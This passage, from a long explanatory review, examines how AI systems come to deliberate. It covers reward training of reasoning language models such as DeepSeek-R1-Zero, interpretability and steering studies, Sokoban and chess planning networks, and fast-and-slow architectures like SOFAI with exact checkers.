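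To check, they trained probes, which are very simple classifiers that predict a particular fact from a network's activity. Each probe received only the 32 numbers that one layer stored for one square. The probes predicted the network's future moves far better than similar classifiers given only the board. A probe this simple could not have computed those moves from the board, so the information came from the network's own processing.

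When the researchers drew the probes' readings on the board as arrows, the arrows formed routes from boxes to targets. The routes grew in stages, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, with several growing at once. In some levels, an obvious short route appeared first, turned out to be blocked, and was replaced by a longer one. Making the player stand still for five moves gave the network fifteen more runs through its layers, and the arrows then predicted the player's later actions more accurately.

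A probe can find information that a network never uses, so Bush and colleagues also altered the network's plans. They built levels with a short route, which the network normally takes, and a long one. They added the pattern for "never" to the memory of squares on the short route, and the pattern for the appropriate direction at the start of the long route. The table gives the share of 200 levels of each type that the network then solved by the long route.

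| Plan altered | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Random patterns of similar size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The player's own path | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% | 28–34% |
| The path of a box | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% | 4–32% |

When researchers wrote a plan into the network, it mostly carried out that plan, so the stored routes do guide its moves. Across 50 versions of the network saved during training, those with clearer routes in memory also gained more from extra time.

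This counts as deliberation, and it is a good example of composition. The computation that chooses an ordinary move also extends the plan while the player stands still, so the network deliberates by repeating its quick operation. The designers built in the repetition and a memory laid out like the grid, which suits this game well. But Bush and colleagues also found evidence of planning in a network that ran through its layers only once per move, and in a different type of network called a ResNet. They leave open whether a general-purpose network can learn to plan in any environment.

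### How DeepSeek trained R1-Zero

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero to reason without showing it worked solutions during that training. The company started with DeepSeek-V3-Base, a base model, meaning a language model trained only to continue text. It had 671 billion parameters and had been trained on 14.8 trillion tokens.

Each round of training went as follows.

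1. The program took 32 questions with checkable answers, in subjects such as mathematics and coding, and put each into a template. The template said that the assistant first thinks through the problem and then answers, with special tags around each part.
2. The model wrote 16 responses to each question, each up to 32,768 tokens long.
3. Fixed rules scored each response. One reward was for a correct final answer and another, with equal weight, was for using the tags properly. Nothing scored the reasoning itself.
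4. The program compared each response with the other 15 to the same question and gave it an advantage: *(its reward − the group's average reward) ÷ the group's standard deviation*.
5. It adjusted the parameters so that responses with a positive advantage became more likely and those with a negative one less likely. Two limits kept each change small.

Suppose all 16 responses use the tags properly and four have the right answer. The average reward for correctness is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right response gets an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If only one is right, its advantage is about 3.9, so training strongly reinforces rare successes. If none is right, every response's reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from the question. This kind of training can therefore start only from problems the model already solves sometimes.

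DeepSeek trained the model for 10,400 rounds, using about 5.3 million responses. On the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition for strong high-school students, accuracy on a single attempt rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Taking the most common of 16 answers raised it to 86.7%. The average response grew longer throughout training, and both length and accuracy jumped after round 8,200, when DeepSeek doubled the length limit. The model increasingly checked its work and tried alternatives. At one point it suddenly began to use "wait" much more often when reconsidering a step.

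Reasoning models in general probably don't write longer text just to pad their answers rather than to deliberate, because accuracy collapsed when He and colleagues erased the chain of reasoning. DeepSeek also reports that the later model, R1, uses fewer tokens on simple problems than on complex ones, though it still uses too many on some simple questions. So one network can learn at least part of the decision about how much to deliberate.

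R1-Zero's answers were hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. To fix this, DeepSeek trained R1 with a longer procedure that began with thousands of examples of readable, conversational reasoning. After the first stage, the model scored only 59.0% on AIME, which DeepSeek attributes to the small number of examples. Further training raised the score to 79.8%, barely above R1-Zero's. The examples mainly made R1's reasoning more readable.

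DeepSeek acknowledges that V3-Base, the model from which it trained R1-Zero, was trained on a great deal of mathematics and code, including written reasoning, and that some web pages in the training data contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. Researchers disputed at length how much R1-Zero learned from the reward and how much it had already learned from text.

### Whether the base model could already do it

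Researchers can test what reward training adds by giving the base model many more attempts. Pass@*k* is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in *k* attempts. A model that solves a problem in 2% of attempts has a pass@1 of 2% on that problem, but a pass@256 above 99%.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared open models before and after reward training on mathematics, coding and problems with images. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models caught up and then overtook them as attempts increased to the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more problems than its trained version at 128 attempts. In one training run, the share of training problems solved in one attempt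 rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved within 256 attempts fell.

A base model could do well on this measure by luck, because a wrong argument can end in the right number. Yue and colleagues therefore read the chains of thought for the hardest problems each model solved. On a set of school-level word problems, the base model solved 25 problems in under 5% of its attempts, and it produced at least one sound argument for 24 of them. The trained model did so for 23 of 25. The coding results support the same conclusion, and it is very hard to pass a full set of software tests by guessing.

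They concluded that the training made the base model's existing solutions more likely but added no new ones. They limited this conclusion to the methods of the time and suggested that longer training, better exploration or interaction over several turns might do more.

Later studies of what changes inside the trained models mostly agree. *Sparse but Critical* (2026) compared the two models' predictions token by token and found that, even where they differed most, training usually promoted a token already among the base model's leading candidates. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) found that training changed a model's outputs without reshaping its internal representation of arithmetic errors. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 word problems that a small model got wrong before training and right afterwards. The base model solved all 29 when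 given 64 attempts at each. Much of the early improvement came from better formatting, but 2,000 further training steps raised accuracy from 30.0% to 40.8% even under a scoring rule that ignored format.

Although training mostly re-ranks existing options, it can still produce new abilities, because small changes multiply over a long solution. Suppose that a problem requires five good decisions in a row and the base model makes each one correctly half the time. It solves the problem in 3% of attempts, so 256 attempts almost always include a success. With twenty such decisions, it succeeds about once in a million attempts, and a set of 256 attempts has only about a 1 in 4,000 chance of including a success. If training raises the chance of each good decision to 95% by re-ranking options the base model already had, the model solves the short problem in 77% of attempts and the long one in 36%.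 Training only reduces the number of attempts needed for the short problem, but it makes the long one solvable when no practical amount of sampling from the base model would have been enough.

Whether training expands what a model can do therefore depends on how many attempts a fair test allows. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) defines expansion as solving a problem that the base model could not solve in any number of attempts. Hardly any training could meet that standard, because a language model that gives every token some probability would eventually write any finite solution. Yue and colleagues make a similar point about astronomically large numbers of attempts, and restrict their claim to realistic numbers.

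### Learning to put skills together

If training can make long sequences of steps reliable, its effects should be clearest on problems that require combining skills. *Composition-RL* (2026) joined pairs of existing problems so that the answer to the first supplied a value needed in the second. It trained some models on these two-part problems and others only on the originals. The table gives their average accuracy on three-part problems, which neither group had trained on.

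| Model size (billions of parameters) | Trained on original problems | Trained on two-part problems |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 40.3% | 69.4% |
| 8 | 46.4% | 73.7% |
| 14 | 70.1% | 80.4% |
| 30 | 58.5% | 78.4% |

Practice in carrying one result forward helped the models carry two. The control rules in the Common Model's multiplication do similar work.

Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, found similar results in Countdown, a game in which players combine given numbers to reach a target. For example, 25, 30, 3 and 4 can make 32 as (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. After reward training, a model could handle more numbers than it had practised with and build expressions with structures that were new to it. It learned expressions that split evenly into two smaller calculations before it learned long chains, and some of the chains remained difficult.

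*OMEGA* (2025) found that training often raised accuracy on individual mathematical skills above 69%, but the gains did not reliably extend to problems that combined those skills. For instance, accuracy did not improve on problems that combined greatest common divisors with polynomial roots. On problems that needed a new kind of strategy, accuracy stayed near zero in most settings. These results are from mid-2025, so they are a poor guide to what current models can do, but they show that a model can learn individual skills without learning to combine them.

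*The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models* (2026) describes work by Sun and colleagues in which models learned to solve problems they had never solved at first, provided that the reward was fine-grained enough. Someone has to design such a reward, so this result depended more on human design than R1-Zero's did. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) also argues that training can give a model abilities its base model lacks.

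*Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a review of the dispute, concludes that the effect of training depends on how close a task is to what the base model can already do. Training mostly makes the model more reliable on tasks where it often succeeds, and may produce new behaviour on tasks near the edge of its ability. This fits both Yue and colleagues' results and the arithmetic of long solutions.

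### Habits that training can strengthen

Some base models improve far more than others when trained with the same reward. In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) trained Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama, with about three billion parameters each, to solve Countdown puzzles. Both models started out equally bad, but after 250 training steps Qwen solved about 60% of the puzzles and Llama about 30%.

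Gandhi and colleagues traced the difference to four habits in the models' writing: checking results, backtracking from a failed attempt, setting subgoals, and working backward from the target. Before training, Qwen did all four more often than Llama. During training, Qwen's checking and backtracking increased while Llama's remained rare.

To test whether the habits caused the improvement, the researchers trained Llama to imitate examples of them written by another language model, then repeated the reward training. Llama now did about as well as Qwen. It did equally well when all the examples reached wrong answers, so it was not learning solutions from them. Examples of the same length filled with meaningless tokens did not help, which shows that extra length alone was not enough.

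The most informative experiment changed the text Llama was trained on before reward training. Gandhi and colleagues sorted mathematical web pages by whether the four habits appeared in them, then used a larger model to rewrite both groups in the same question-and-answer format, with 8.3 million tokens in each. After reward training, Llama matched Qwen if it had first been trained on the pages rich in these habits, but improved little if it had been trained on the others. Both sets contained the same amount of mathematical text, so the style of reasoning made the difference.

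These results come from one game and two small models, so they do not show that every form of deliberation needs such a start. But they suggest that R1-Zero first learned checking and rethinking from text in which people wrote down how they worked things out, and that reward training then reinforced the habits that led to right answers. Reward training also changed the habits. Late in training, Qwen wrote fewer comments such as "8*35 is 280 which is too high" and instead tried one expression after another until one worked.

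### Steering a base model through a problem

If reward training mainly teaches a model when to use abilities it already has, a base model should reason well when an outside signal supplies the timing. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2025) tested this with nine pairs of models, each a base model and a reasoning model made from it.

They sorted the sentences in each reasoning model's chains of thought into 5 to 15 kinds, such as checking a result or setting a subgoal. For each kind, they found a steering vector, a set of numbers that pushes the base model toward writing that kind of sentence when added to its internal activity. They then had the base model write the solution while the reasoning model processed the same text. Whenever the two models predicted different next tokens, they used the reasoning model's activity to choose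 which vector to add.

For the four pairs trained by reward alone, steering closed an average of about 76% of the accuracy gap between the base model and the reasoning model, although it affected only 5–12% of tokens. On school-level word problems, for example, steering raised the largest base model's accuracy from 69.5% to 95.5%, compared with 97.2% for its reasoning model. On a harder set of competition problems, it raised accuracy from 61.1% to 81.8%, compared with 95.8% for the reasoning model.

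Venhoff and colleagues then randomized parts of the method in two of these pairs and found that both the choice and the content of the steering mattered. Choosing at random which kind of sentence to steer toward cut the recovery from about 77% to 20–28%, and using random vectors made the models worse than they were without steering.

By contrast, steering closed only about 11% of the gap for distilled models, which learned from a stronger model's chains of thought. Yue and colleagues found that a distilled model kept its lead over its base model no matter how many attempts both had. Together, these results suggest that distillation can add new ways of reasoning, while reward training mostly organises the ones already there. Venhoff and colleagues acknowledge that the 11% figure might instead be due to a weakness in how they found the steering vectors.

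The paper's title slightly overstates what base models can do. A reasoning model read every token, identified where steering was needed and chose the vector. The steering vectors were also trained using its predictions. If deliberation includes deciding what to do next, the base model did only part of it. In terms of the multiplication example, the base model could carry out the steps, but the reasoning model supplied much of the control.

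Most of these studies also relied on one family of models, Qwen2.5, which may be unusual. Rulin Shao and colleagues reported in 2025 that training a Qwen2.5 math model with random rewards raised its score on a standard test by about 21 percentage points, compared with about 29 for correct rewards. Random rewards did little for other families. Qwen2.5 may therefore already have more reasoning ability that training can easily bring out than most base models do. If so, these studies would understate how much reward training teaches other models.

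### Several steps within one pass

Language models usually deliberate by writing out intermediate steps, but even an immediate answer can depend on intermediate results. In 2025, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku produced some of its answers. They built an approximate copy of the model from units that respond to recognisable concepts and followed how these units influenced one another. They then tested their findings by changing the corresponding activity in the original model.

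In one prompt, the researchers asked the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas, and it answered "Austin" without writing any steps. Inside the model, activity for Dallas led to activity for Texas, which combined with the request for a capital to produce "Austin". When the researchers replaced the activity for Texas with activity for California, the model answered "Sacramento". The model therefore used the state as an intermediate result, though the researchers also found a more direct connection from Dallas to Austin.

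They also found planning. When the model had to complete a rhyming couplet, it activated possible rhymes such as "rabbit" before starting the second line, then wrote a line that ended with one of them. When they suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a different line that ended with another word. The method gave a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, so these cases show what can happen in a pass but not how often it does.

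In 2024, Erik Jenner and colleagues studied a comparable case outside language, the chess network of Leela Chess Zero running without its usual search. In positions with one clearly best line of play, a probe of the network's internal activity during a single pass could predict its own move two turns ahead with 92% accuracy. The network had learned partly by imitating the results of search, so its foresight is an example of a quick process that learned to do what a slow one did.

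How many reasoning steps a model can complete in one pass depends on how early each step finishes. In 2024, Eden Biran and colleagues studied two-step factual questions that models got wrong. They copied activity from a later layer back into an earlier one, which in effect let the model run some layers twice. In up to 66% of the failures, at least one such copy produced the right answer. In those cases the model had apparently computed the intermediate fact, but too late to use it, as one would expect in a network with a fixed number of layers.

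Writing out intermediate steps also helps models combine facts they learned separately. In a 2024 study, Mikita Balesni and colleagues taught models pairs of invented facts, with each fact in a separate document. The models could combine the two facts when they wrote down the link between them, but did no better than chance when they had to answer immediately. A single pass should easily have enough depth for two steps, so depth was not the only obstacle. Writing down the intermediate fact made it a new input, which the model could use like the words of a question.

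Quick answers in these models can therefore contain a few steps, so quick and deliberate answers are less distinct than their names suggest.

### What the designers supplied

Nobody programmed any of these systems with a method of planning or reasoning, but none of them started from nothing either.

| System | What people supplied | What training produced |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues' network | A recurrent memory, rewards, many rounds of one game | Choices that look planned |
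| Sokoban networks | A memory laid out like the grid, repeated processing, rewards for progress | Routes in memory that grow, change and guide moves |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | A model trained on human text, instructions to think first, room to write, questions with checkable answers | Longer chains with more checking and rethinking |

The Sokoban network is the cleanest evidence that reward alone can produce deliberation, because its training included no examples of anyone planning. However, its architecture suits the game. The language model has a much more general architecture, but it had already been trained on many examples of people reasoning, and its loop was also there from the start.

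Training a large language model on text with no written reasoning, then rewarding it for right answers, would separate these influences. Gandhi and colleagues' comparison of the two groups of web pages is a small step toward that experiment. Their result suggests that such a model would be slow to learn to deliberate, if it learned to at all. But the Llama model they started with had already been trained on plenty of ordinary text, and they trained it for only 250 steps.

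### Composition, learned origin and shared parts

The training experiments support each of the three claims to a different degree.

The claim that deliberation is learned has the best support. Through training, models learned which routes to extend in Sokoban and when to check their work or start again in mathematics, but designers provided the loop and memory that let these routines run. Language models also did much of this learning from people's writing, before they were trained with rewards. This resembles Conway-Smith and West's account of how people come to reason logically.

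The evidence for composition is good in Sokoban and incomplete in language models. A chain of thought consists of ordinary next-token predictions, but so does everything else a language model writes. The strict test is whether the model could answer each step's question immediately if someone asked it separately. A line such as "8 × 35 = 280" may well pass, but a line that abandons one approach for another doesn't answer a question that a user would ask. Venhoff and colleagues' results suggest that learning when to write such lines is a large part of what reward training adds. None of these studies ran the strict test directly, by taking the steps from a trained model's chains and putting each one to the same model without letting it write anything first.

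The researchers built each of these systems as a single network, so the experiments show that quick answers and deliberation can share parts, but not that training would produce sharing if separate parts were available. A single network can also contain some separation. DeepSeek-V3, for instance, uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for any one token, so quick answers and long chains of reasoning might rely on partly different sets. The small share of tokens that Venhoff and colleagues had to steer suggests a large overlap between ordinary prediction and reasoning. Disabling parts of the network would be a stronger test. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, disabling a small set of internal features linked to arithmetic substantially reduced mathematical accuracy. To measure sharing, an experimenter would need to do the same and compare the loss of accuracy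 on immediate answers with the loss on answers that follow a chain of reasoning.

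## AI systems built with separate fast and slow parts

The networks in the training experiments had to develop deliberation within a single set of parameters. Engineers can also build the slow process as a separate component and write rules for when it takes over. SOFAI, short for Slow and Fast AI, does this and explicitly imitates System 1 and System 2. *Fast, slow, and metacognitive thinking in AI* (Bergamaschi Ganapini, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) contrasts SOFAI with systems that follow the Common Model, where it describes the distinction between System 1 and System 2 as "emergent, not explicit". SOFAI has fast solvers, slow solvers and a third program that governs both.

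### How SOFAI decides when to deliberate

In SOFAI, a fast solver relies only on past experience, while a slow solver searches, draws inferences or works through steps in some other way. Both solve the same kind of problem, whereas in some robots a slow network sets goals and a fast one controls the joints. Every problem goes first to a fast solver, which returns a proposed answer and its confidence in that answer. A metacognitive module, which reasons about the system's own reasoning, then evaluates the proposal and decides whether to call the slow solver, which never starts on its own.

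In SOFAI's main experiment, which involved finding a way across a grid, the module worked roughly as follows for each move.

1. It measured its trust in the fast solver as the lower of two numbers: the solver's confidence in this move, and the share of its past moves that had broken no constraint.
2. It accepted the move at once if trust exceeded a risk-aversion setting between 0 and 1 and the current attempt was going about as well as usual.
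3. Otherwise, it divided the time the slow solver would probably need by the time left. If there was too little time, it accepted the move.
4. If there was enough, it compared the rewards it expected from the slow solver and from the proposed move. It called the slow solver if the expected gain was at least as large as the cost in time.

The last step roughly estimates the value of computation, a quantity from the theory of metareasoning. The module avoids much of the computation needed for this estimate because it uses averages over past attempts, and because the quick check in the second step often makes the estimate unnecessary.

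After every 25 attempts, the module also reworks the most recent fifth of its records using only the slow solver (Fabiano, Ganapini and colleagues, 2025, *Thinking Fast and Slow in Human and Machine Intelligence*). If the slow solver would have done better, the module calls it more readily from then on.

### The grid experiment

Bergamaschi Ganapini and colleagues randomly generated 10 grids and had SOFAI make 500 trips across each. They did not tell SOFAI where the goal was or which squares and directions of movement carried penalties. SOFAI lost 4 points for each move and 50 for each broken constraint, and gained 10 for reaching the goal, so rewards were usually negative and those closer to zero were better. One move in ten could end on a square other than the intended one.

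The fast solver moved at random a fixed share of the time. Otherwise, it looked up past moves from the same square and chose the one that had led to the best results. The slow solver imitated a person weighing options. Its attention switched between safety and a short route, and its preferences built up until the preference for one move reached a threshold. The table gives the averages when the fast solver moved at random 25% of the time, with standard deviations in brackets.

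| System | Reward | Time per trip (milliseconds) | Moves per trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast solver alone | −452.64 (652.03) | 1.32 (1.22) | 12.15 (15.30) |
| Slow solver alone | −208.07 (436.69) | 235.84 (337.64) | 11.47 (16.25) |
| SOFAI | −121.50 (191.13) | 69.55 (186.78) | 9.44 (11.93) |

SOFAI earned a higher reward than the slow solver alone, in less than a third of the time. Good allocation should save time, but the higher reward is more surprising. In the earlier allocation example, the fast process could save resources but never improve an answer. Here, the fast solver must sometimes have chosen a better move than the slow solver would have.

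With experience, SOFAI also came to rely more on the fast solver. When that solver never moved at random, it took over most of the moves after about 150 trips. When it always moved at random, SOFAI kept using mainly the slow solver and used it even more after about 250 trips. The shift to the fast solver was possible because both solvers' moves went into a shared record, so the fast solver could use the slow solver's successes as examples. Booch and colleagues had proposed this in their original plan for SOFAI. This is a simple form of distillation that uses a growing table of results instead of a trained network.

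Raising the risk-aversion setting from 0 to 1 increased the slow solver's share of moves from 22% to 34% and cut broken constraints from 1.75 to 0.94 per trip. The results in the table come from the setting of 1. At 0, SOFAI's average reward was −201.44, hardly better than the slow solver's.

The standard deviations are larger than most of the averages, so individual trips varied widely. Five thousand trips are enough to estimate an average over these ten grids fairly well, but ten grids is a small sample, and further runs in the paper's appendix gave different results. With the same number of penalised directions and the same fast solver, the slow solver alone averaged −157.71, and SOFAI with reflection averaged −195.66 in about a third of the time. Across the 60 combinations of settings in the appendix, SOFAI was faster than the slow solver in 56 but earned a higher reward in only one.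 These results suggest that SOFAI dependably saves time but does not dependably improve quality.

The slow solver also started with an advantage, because its estimates of each move's value came from an earlier round of reinforcement learning on the grids, whereas the fast solver had to build up its record during the experiment. Bergamaschi Ganapini and colleagues compared SOFAI only with its own parts. They did not train a single network that could spend more or less time on a move, so the experiment is not evidence that separate solvers work better than a single network.

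### A language model as the fast solver

Fabiano and colleagues also used SOFAI for planning problems, such as rearranging stacks of blocks one block at a time. The fast solver was Plansformer, a language model trained to write plans. The slow solver was either FastDownward or LPG, both conventional planning programs. A validator simulated each of Plansformer's plans, and SOFAI ran the slow solver if the plan failed. The table gives averages over six kinds of problem, with 100 problems of each kind and a limit of 60 seconds per problem.

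| Planner | Time (seconds) | Correct plans | Shortest possible plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plansformer | 2.21 | 70.8% | 68.0% |
| FastDownward | 17.07 | 76.2% | 76.2% |
| LPG | 0.66 | 100% | 45.5% |
| SOFAI with FastDownward | 8.72 | 84.3% | 81.0% |
| SOFAI with LPG | 2.44 | 100% | 76.2% |

Although LPG was labelled a slow solver, it was more than three times as fast as the language model and never failed. However, it often produced needlessly long plans, and the language model contributed shorter ones. The combination worked because the two programs had different weaknesses and the validator could catch the language model's mistakes, and the difference in their speeds mattered little.

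### Searching with a learned network

In the grid version of SOFAI, the slow solver does not use the fast solver's output. Game-playing programs connect their fast and slow parts much more closely. In 2016, DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, by combining learned networks with a search through possible moves. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook, relates learning to System 1 and planning to System 2.

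In 2017, two groups published versions of a training loop in which the fast and slow parts improve each other. Anthony, Tian and Barber called theirs expert iteration in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (2017). DeepMind used its version in AlphaGo Zero and then in AlphaZero, which learned Go, chess and shogi by playing against itself.

1. The network plays games against itself, which supplies a set of positions.
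2. In each position, a search program tries out many continuations and records how often it explored each move.
3. Training adjusts the network so that it predicts the search's preferences immediately.
4. The search uses the improved network to choose which continuations to explore, and the loop repeats.

People wrote the search program, which simulates thousands of continuations and uses a formula to decide which move to explore next. In expert iteration, the formula scores a move by adding its average result so far, a bonus if the search has rarely tried it, and a second bonus from the network equal to 100*p* ÷ (*n* + 1), where *p* is the probability the network gives the move and *n* is how often the search has already tried it. If the network gives a move a probability of 0.4, the second bonus is 40 before the first try and 0.4 after 99 tries. The network's probabilities therefore dominate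 early on and matter less as the search collects evidence.

Anthony and colleagues tested each half of the loop on Hex, a game in which players race to connect opposite sides of a board. They first trained a network to imitate a plain search that ran 10,000 simulations per move. Playing without any search, the network won 87 of 162 games against the search it had imitated. A search guided by a network then won 97% of its games against the plain version. Using the network halved the speed of the search, but this made little difference, since a plain search with twice the simulations won only 56% of its games.

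In chess, adding search to a fixed network greatly improves its play. Players' strength is usually measured in Elo points. A player with a 100-point lead over an opponent scores about 64% of the available game points, and one with a 400-point lead scores about 91%. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, rated AlphaZero's move-choosing network at 1,777 in a tournament between programs, and the full program at 2,470 with 400 simulations per move. In *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026), search raised one network's rating from 1,658 to 3,251, though the last tenfold increase in search added only 137 points.

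This design largely satisfies the composition criterion. The search runs the network at each new position, and the network's output can also be used to choose a move immediately. But the rules for selecting a branch and averaging its results never produce quick answers, and they resemble the control rules in the Common Model's arithmetic. The design fails the learned-origin criterion because people wrote those rules. The fast and slow processes share some parts, as in the bill-adding machine whose hand-written loop called the original network.

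The network can also learn to run the loop itself. Schultz, Adamek and colleagues (2024), in *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models*, trained a language model on game positions written as text and made it search in two ways. In external search, a separate program directed the search and the model evaluated positions. In internal search, they wrote out search trees up to three moves deep as text and trained the model to generate such trees itself. In one chess position, the model's immediate evaluation favoured the wrong move, but its written search found the only winning one. The model played better when it searched more. It had learned to control the search as well as evaluate positions, though it learned that control by copying a procedure that people had designed.

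| Design | Composition | Learned origin | Shared parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| SOFAI on the grid | No | No | Only the record of past moves |
| AlphaZero, expert iteration | Yes, apart from the control rules | No | The network, but not the search |
| Internal search | Yes, apart from the control rules | Partly, by imitating a designed search | Yes |

### Chess networks that play without search

A network that can learn a search's conclusions might eventually make the search unnecessary. Ruoss and colleagues tested how far this goes in chess. They used Stockfish 16, a leading chess engine, to evaluate every legal move in the positions from 10 million human games, which took about 8,864 days of computing. They then trained a transformer with 270 million parameters to predict the 15 billion evaluations. The transformer plays by evaluating each legal move once and picking the one it rates highest.

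The network reached an Elo rating of 2,895 against people in fast online games and solved 95.4% of a set of chess puzzles. Almost every game soon reaches positions that no one has played before, so the network cannot have done this by memory alone. In the tournament between programs, however, it was rated 2,299, while Stockfish was rated 2,711 with the same thinking time used to produce the training data. The distilled network had learned much of what the search could do, but a large gap remained.

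Researchers have often called such networks grandmaster-level. Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026), in *Beyond Search-Imitation*, avoid the term because the networks' ratings come from fast online games or play against other programs, and none has played at the slower pace of classical tournaments. They also give two reasons why imitating a search is not ideal preparation for playing without one. First, the search explores a move partly to find out whether it is good, so its preferences only approximate the best move for a player who cannot look ahead. Second, a player without search makes mistakes that lead to positions rarely seen in the training games.

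Miłosz and colleagues therefore trained a network of this kind further by having it play itself without search. Its accuracy on puzzles rose from 93.9% to 94.9%, and its playing strength stayed the same or improved slightly. A version trained only on puzzles improved most at tactics but lost roughly 260 Elo points in games.

These networks can still rank another move above an immediate checkmate. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes a position in which the network from Leela Chess Zero, an open project modelled on AlphaZero, could have given checkmate in one move. The network gave that move a probability of 28.8% and a different capture 35.8%. Lin and colleagues traced this ranking to internal features that gave too much weight to a defensive consideration. A program that tried each legal move and checked whether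 the game was over would have found the checkmate with certainty.

The strongest chess programs still use search. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) cites an April 2026 rating list on which Stockfish was rated 3,652 and Leela 3,444. Stockfish has moved toward the mixed design. Its position evaluation was once entirely hand-written, but its developers later put a small learned network inside the existing search, as *PAWN* (2026) describes.

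Progress in fast chess play has also helped programs that deliberate. *Chessformer* (2026) presents a network that plays very well without search. When the Leela team put it inside their full engine, which does search, the engine won several elite tournaments against fields that included Stockfish. One would expect a better fast process to improve the slow one if the slow process consists largely of calls to the fast one.

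### What an exact checker can guarantee

Search is reliable in chess partly because the rules settle which moves are legal and who has won. Some other problems have equally exact tests. Graph colouring means giving each point in a network one of a few colours so that no two connected points match. A colouring can be very hard to find, but it can be checked just by looking at each connection. In mathematics, proof checkers such as Lean accept a proof only if every step follows from fixed rules.

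If a system releases only answers that have passed an exact checker, it may sometimes give no answer, but it cannot give a wrong one, however unreliable the network that proposes the answers. Training can make a network's mistakes rarer, but it cannot provide the same guarantee, because nobody can test every possible input to confirm that no mistakes remain.

A checker also makes repeated attempts useful. The base models that Yue and colleagues tested could often solve a hard problem at least once in hundreds of attempts, but without a checker, users would have no sure way to pick out the right answer.

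*Language Models Coupled with Metacognition Can Outperform Reasoning Models* (Khandelwal, Rossi and colleagues, 2025) describes a system of this kind called SOFAI-LM. A language model with 8 billion parameters proposes an answer without a chain of thought. A checker accepts the answer or lists its errors, in which case the model tries again, up to 15 times. If it still fails, the system calls a reasoning model. The checker examines every connection in graph-colouring problems and runs a set of tests on repaired programs.

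The table compares SOFAI-LM with a version of DeepSeek-R1 that also has 8 billion parameters and reasons in ordinary text.

| Task | SOFAI-LM | Reasoning model alone |
|---|---|---|
| Colouring graphs with 25 points | 42% | 2% |
| Repairing Python programs | 70% | 37% |
| Repairing C++ programs | 73% | 40% |

The gains are large, but the reasoning model had only one attempt and no feedback. In the repair task, the feedback also included a failing case from the tests used for scoring. A fairer comparison would have given the reasoning model the same checker and number of attempts. Both models were also far smaller than the leading ones. The experiment therefore shows the value of a checker more clearly than the value of separate fast and slow models. In some runs, the fast and slow solvers were the same model with the same parameters, IBM's Granite, with reasoning mode switched on for the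 slow one, so only the checker and the loop around it were separate. Khandelwal and colleagues report consistent results for their other combinations of models.

An earlier system by some of the same researchers shows how easily the guarantee can be lost. In *A Neurosymbolic Fast and Slow Architecture for Graph Coloring*, Khandelwal, Pallagani and colleagues (2024) combined a language model with an exact colouring program and reported a success rate 10.5% higher than the program's own. Nearly all the gain came from graphs with no solution. On solvable graphs, the combination did almost exactly as well as the exact program. The system accepted the language model's verdict of "not solvable" without proof, so a program that always gave that answer would have scored 100% on the unsolvable graphs. The researchers acknowledge this limitation. A valid colouring can be checked directly, but proving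 that none exists takes an exhaustive search or a formal argument.

Mathematics provides a more impressive example. In 2024, DeepMind's AlphaProof solved three of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad after people translated them into the formal language Lean. It learned by a method like AlphaZero's, with Lean in place of the rules of a game. A companion system for geometry solved a fourth problem. Some solutions took up to three days. A year later, models from DeepMind and OpenAI each solved five of that year's six problems within the contest's time limit and wrote their proofs in ordinary language.

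Finding hard proofs therefore does not require a separate exact component, but having one reduces how much people must check. Mathematicians had to read the proofs written in ordinary language to confirm them, whereas Lean had already checked every step of AlphaProof's. People only had to confirm that the formal statement matched the intended problem. This reduction matters more as models produce more and longer proofs.

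This is the strongest current case for separation, but it supports separating only the checker, rather than all of deliberation. A single model can propose proofs, both by answering immediately and by reasoning at length. The component that accepts or rejects a proof has to be outside that model, because a model that judged its own proofs could repeat the same mistake in its judgment. The argument also applies only where results can be checked exactly. Software tests can miss a fault, and no program can check whether someone has chosen the right career.

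### How these designs do on the four criteria

The greatest strength of the separate design is that engineers can change one part without changing the others. Bergamaschi Ganapini and colleagues tried five fast solvers in SOFAI without changing the slow one. Fabiano and colleagues raised the share of correct plans from 84.3% to 100% by replacing FastDownward with LPG, without retraining the language model. They put all allocation decisions in one module so that engineers could add or remove a solver without modifying the rest. AlphaZero's parts are less independent, since a new network changes both its quick play and its search. Engineers may welcome this if the new network is better, but they have to test the whole program again.

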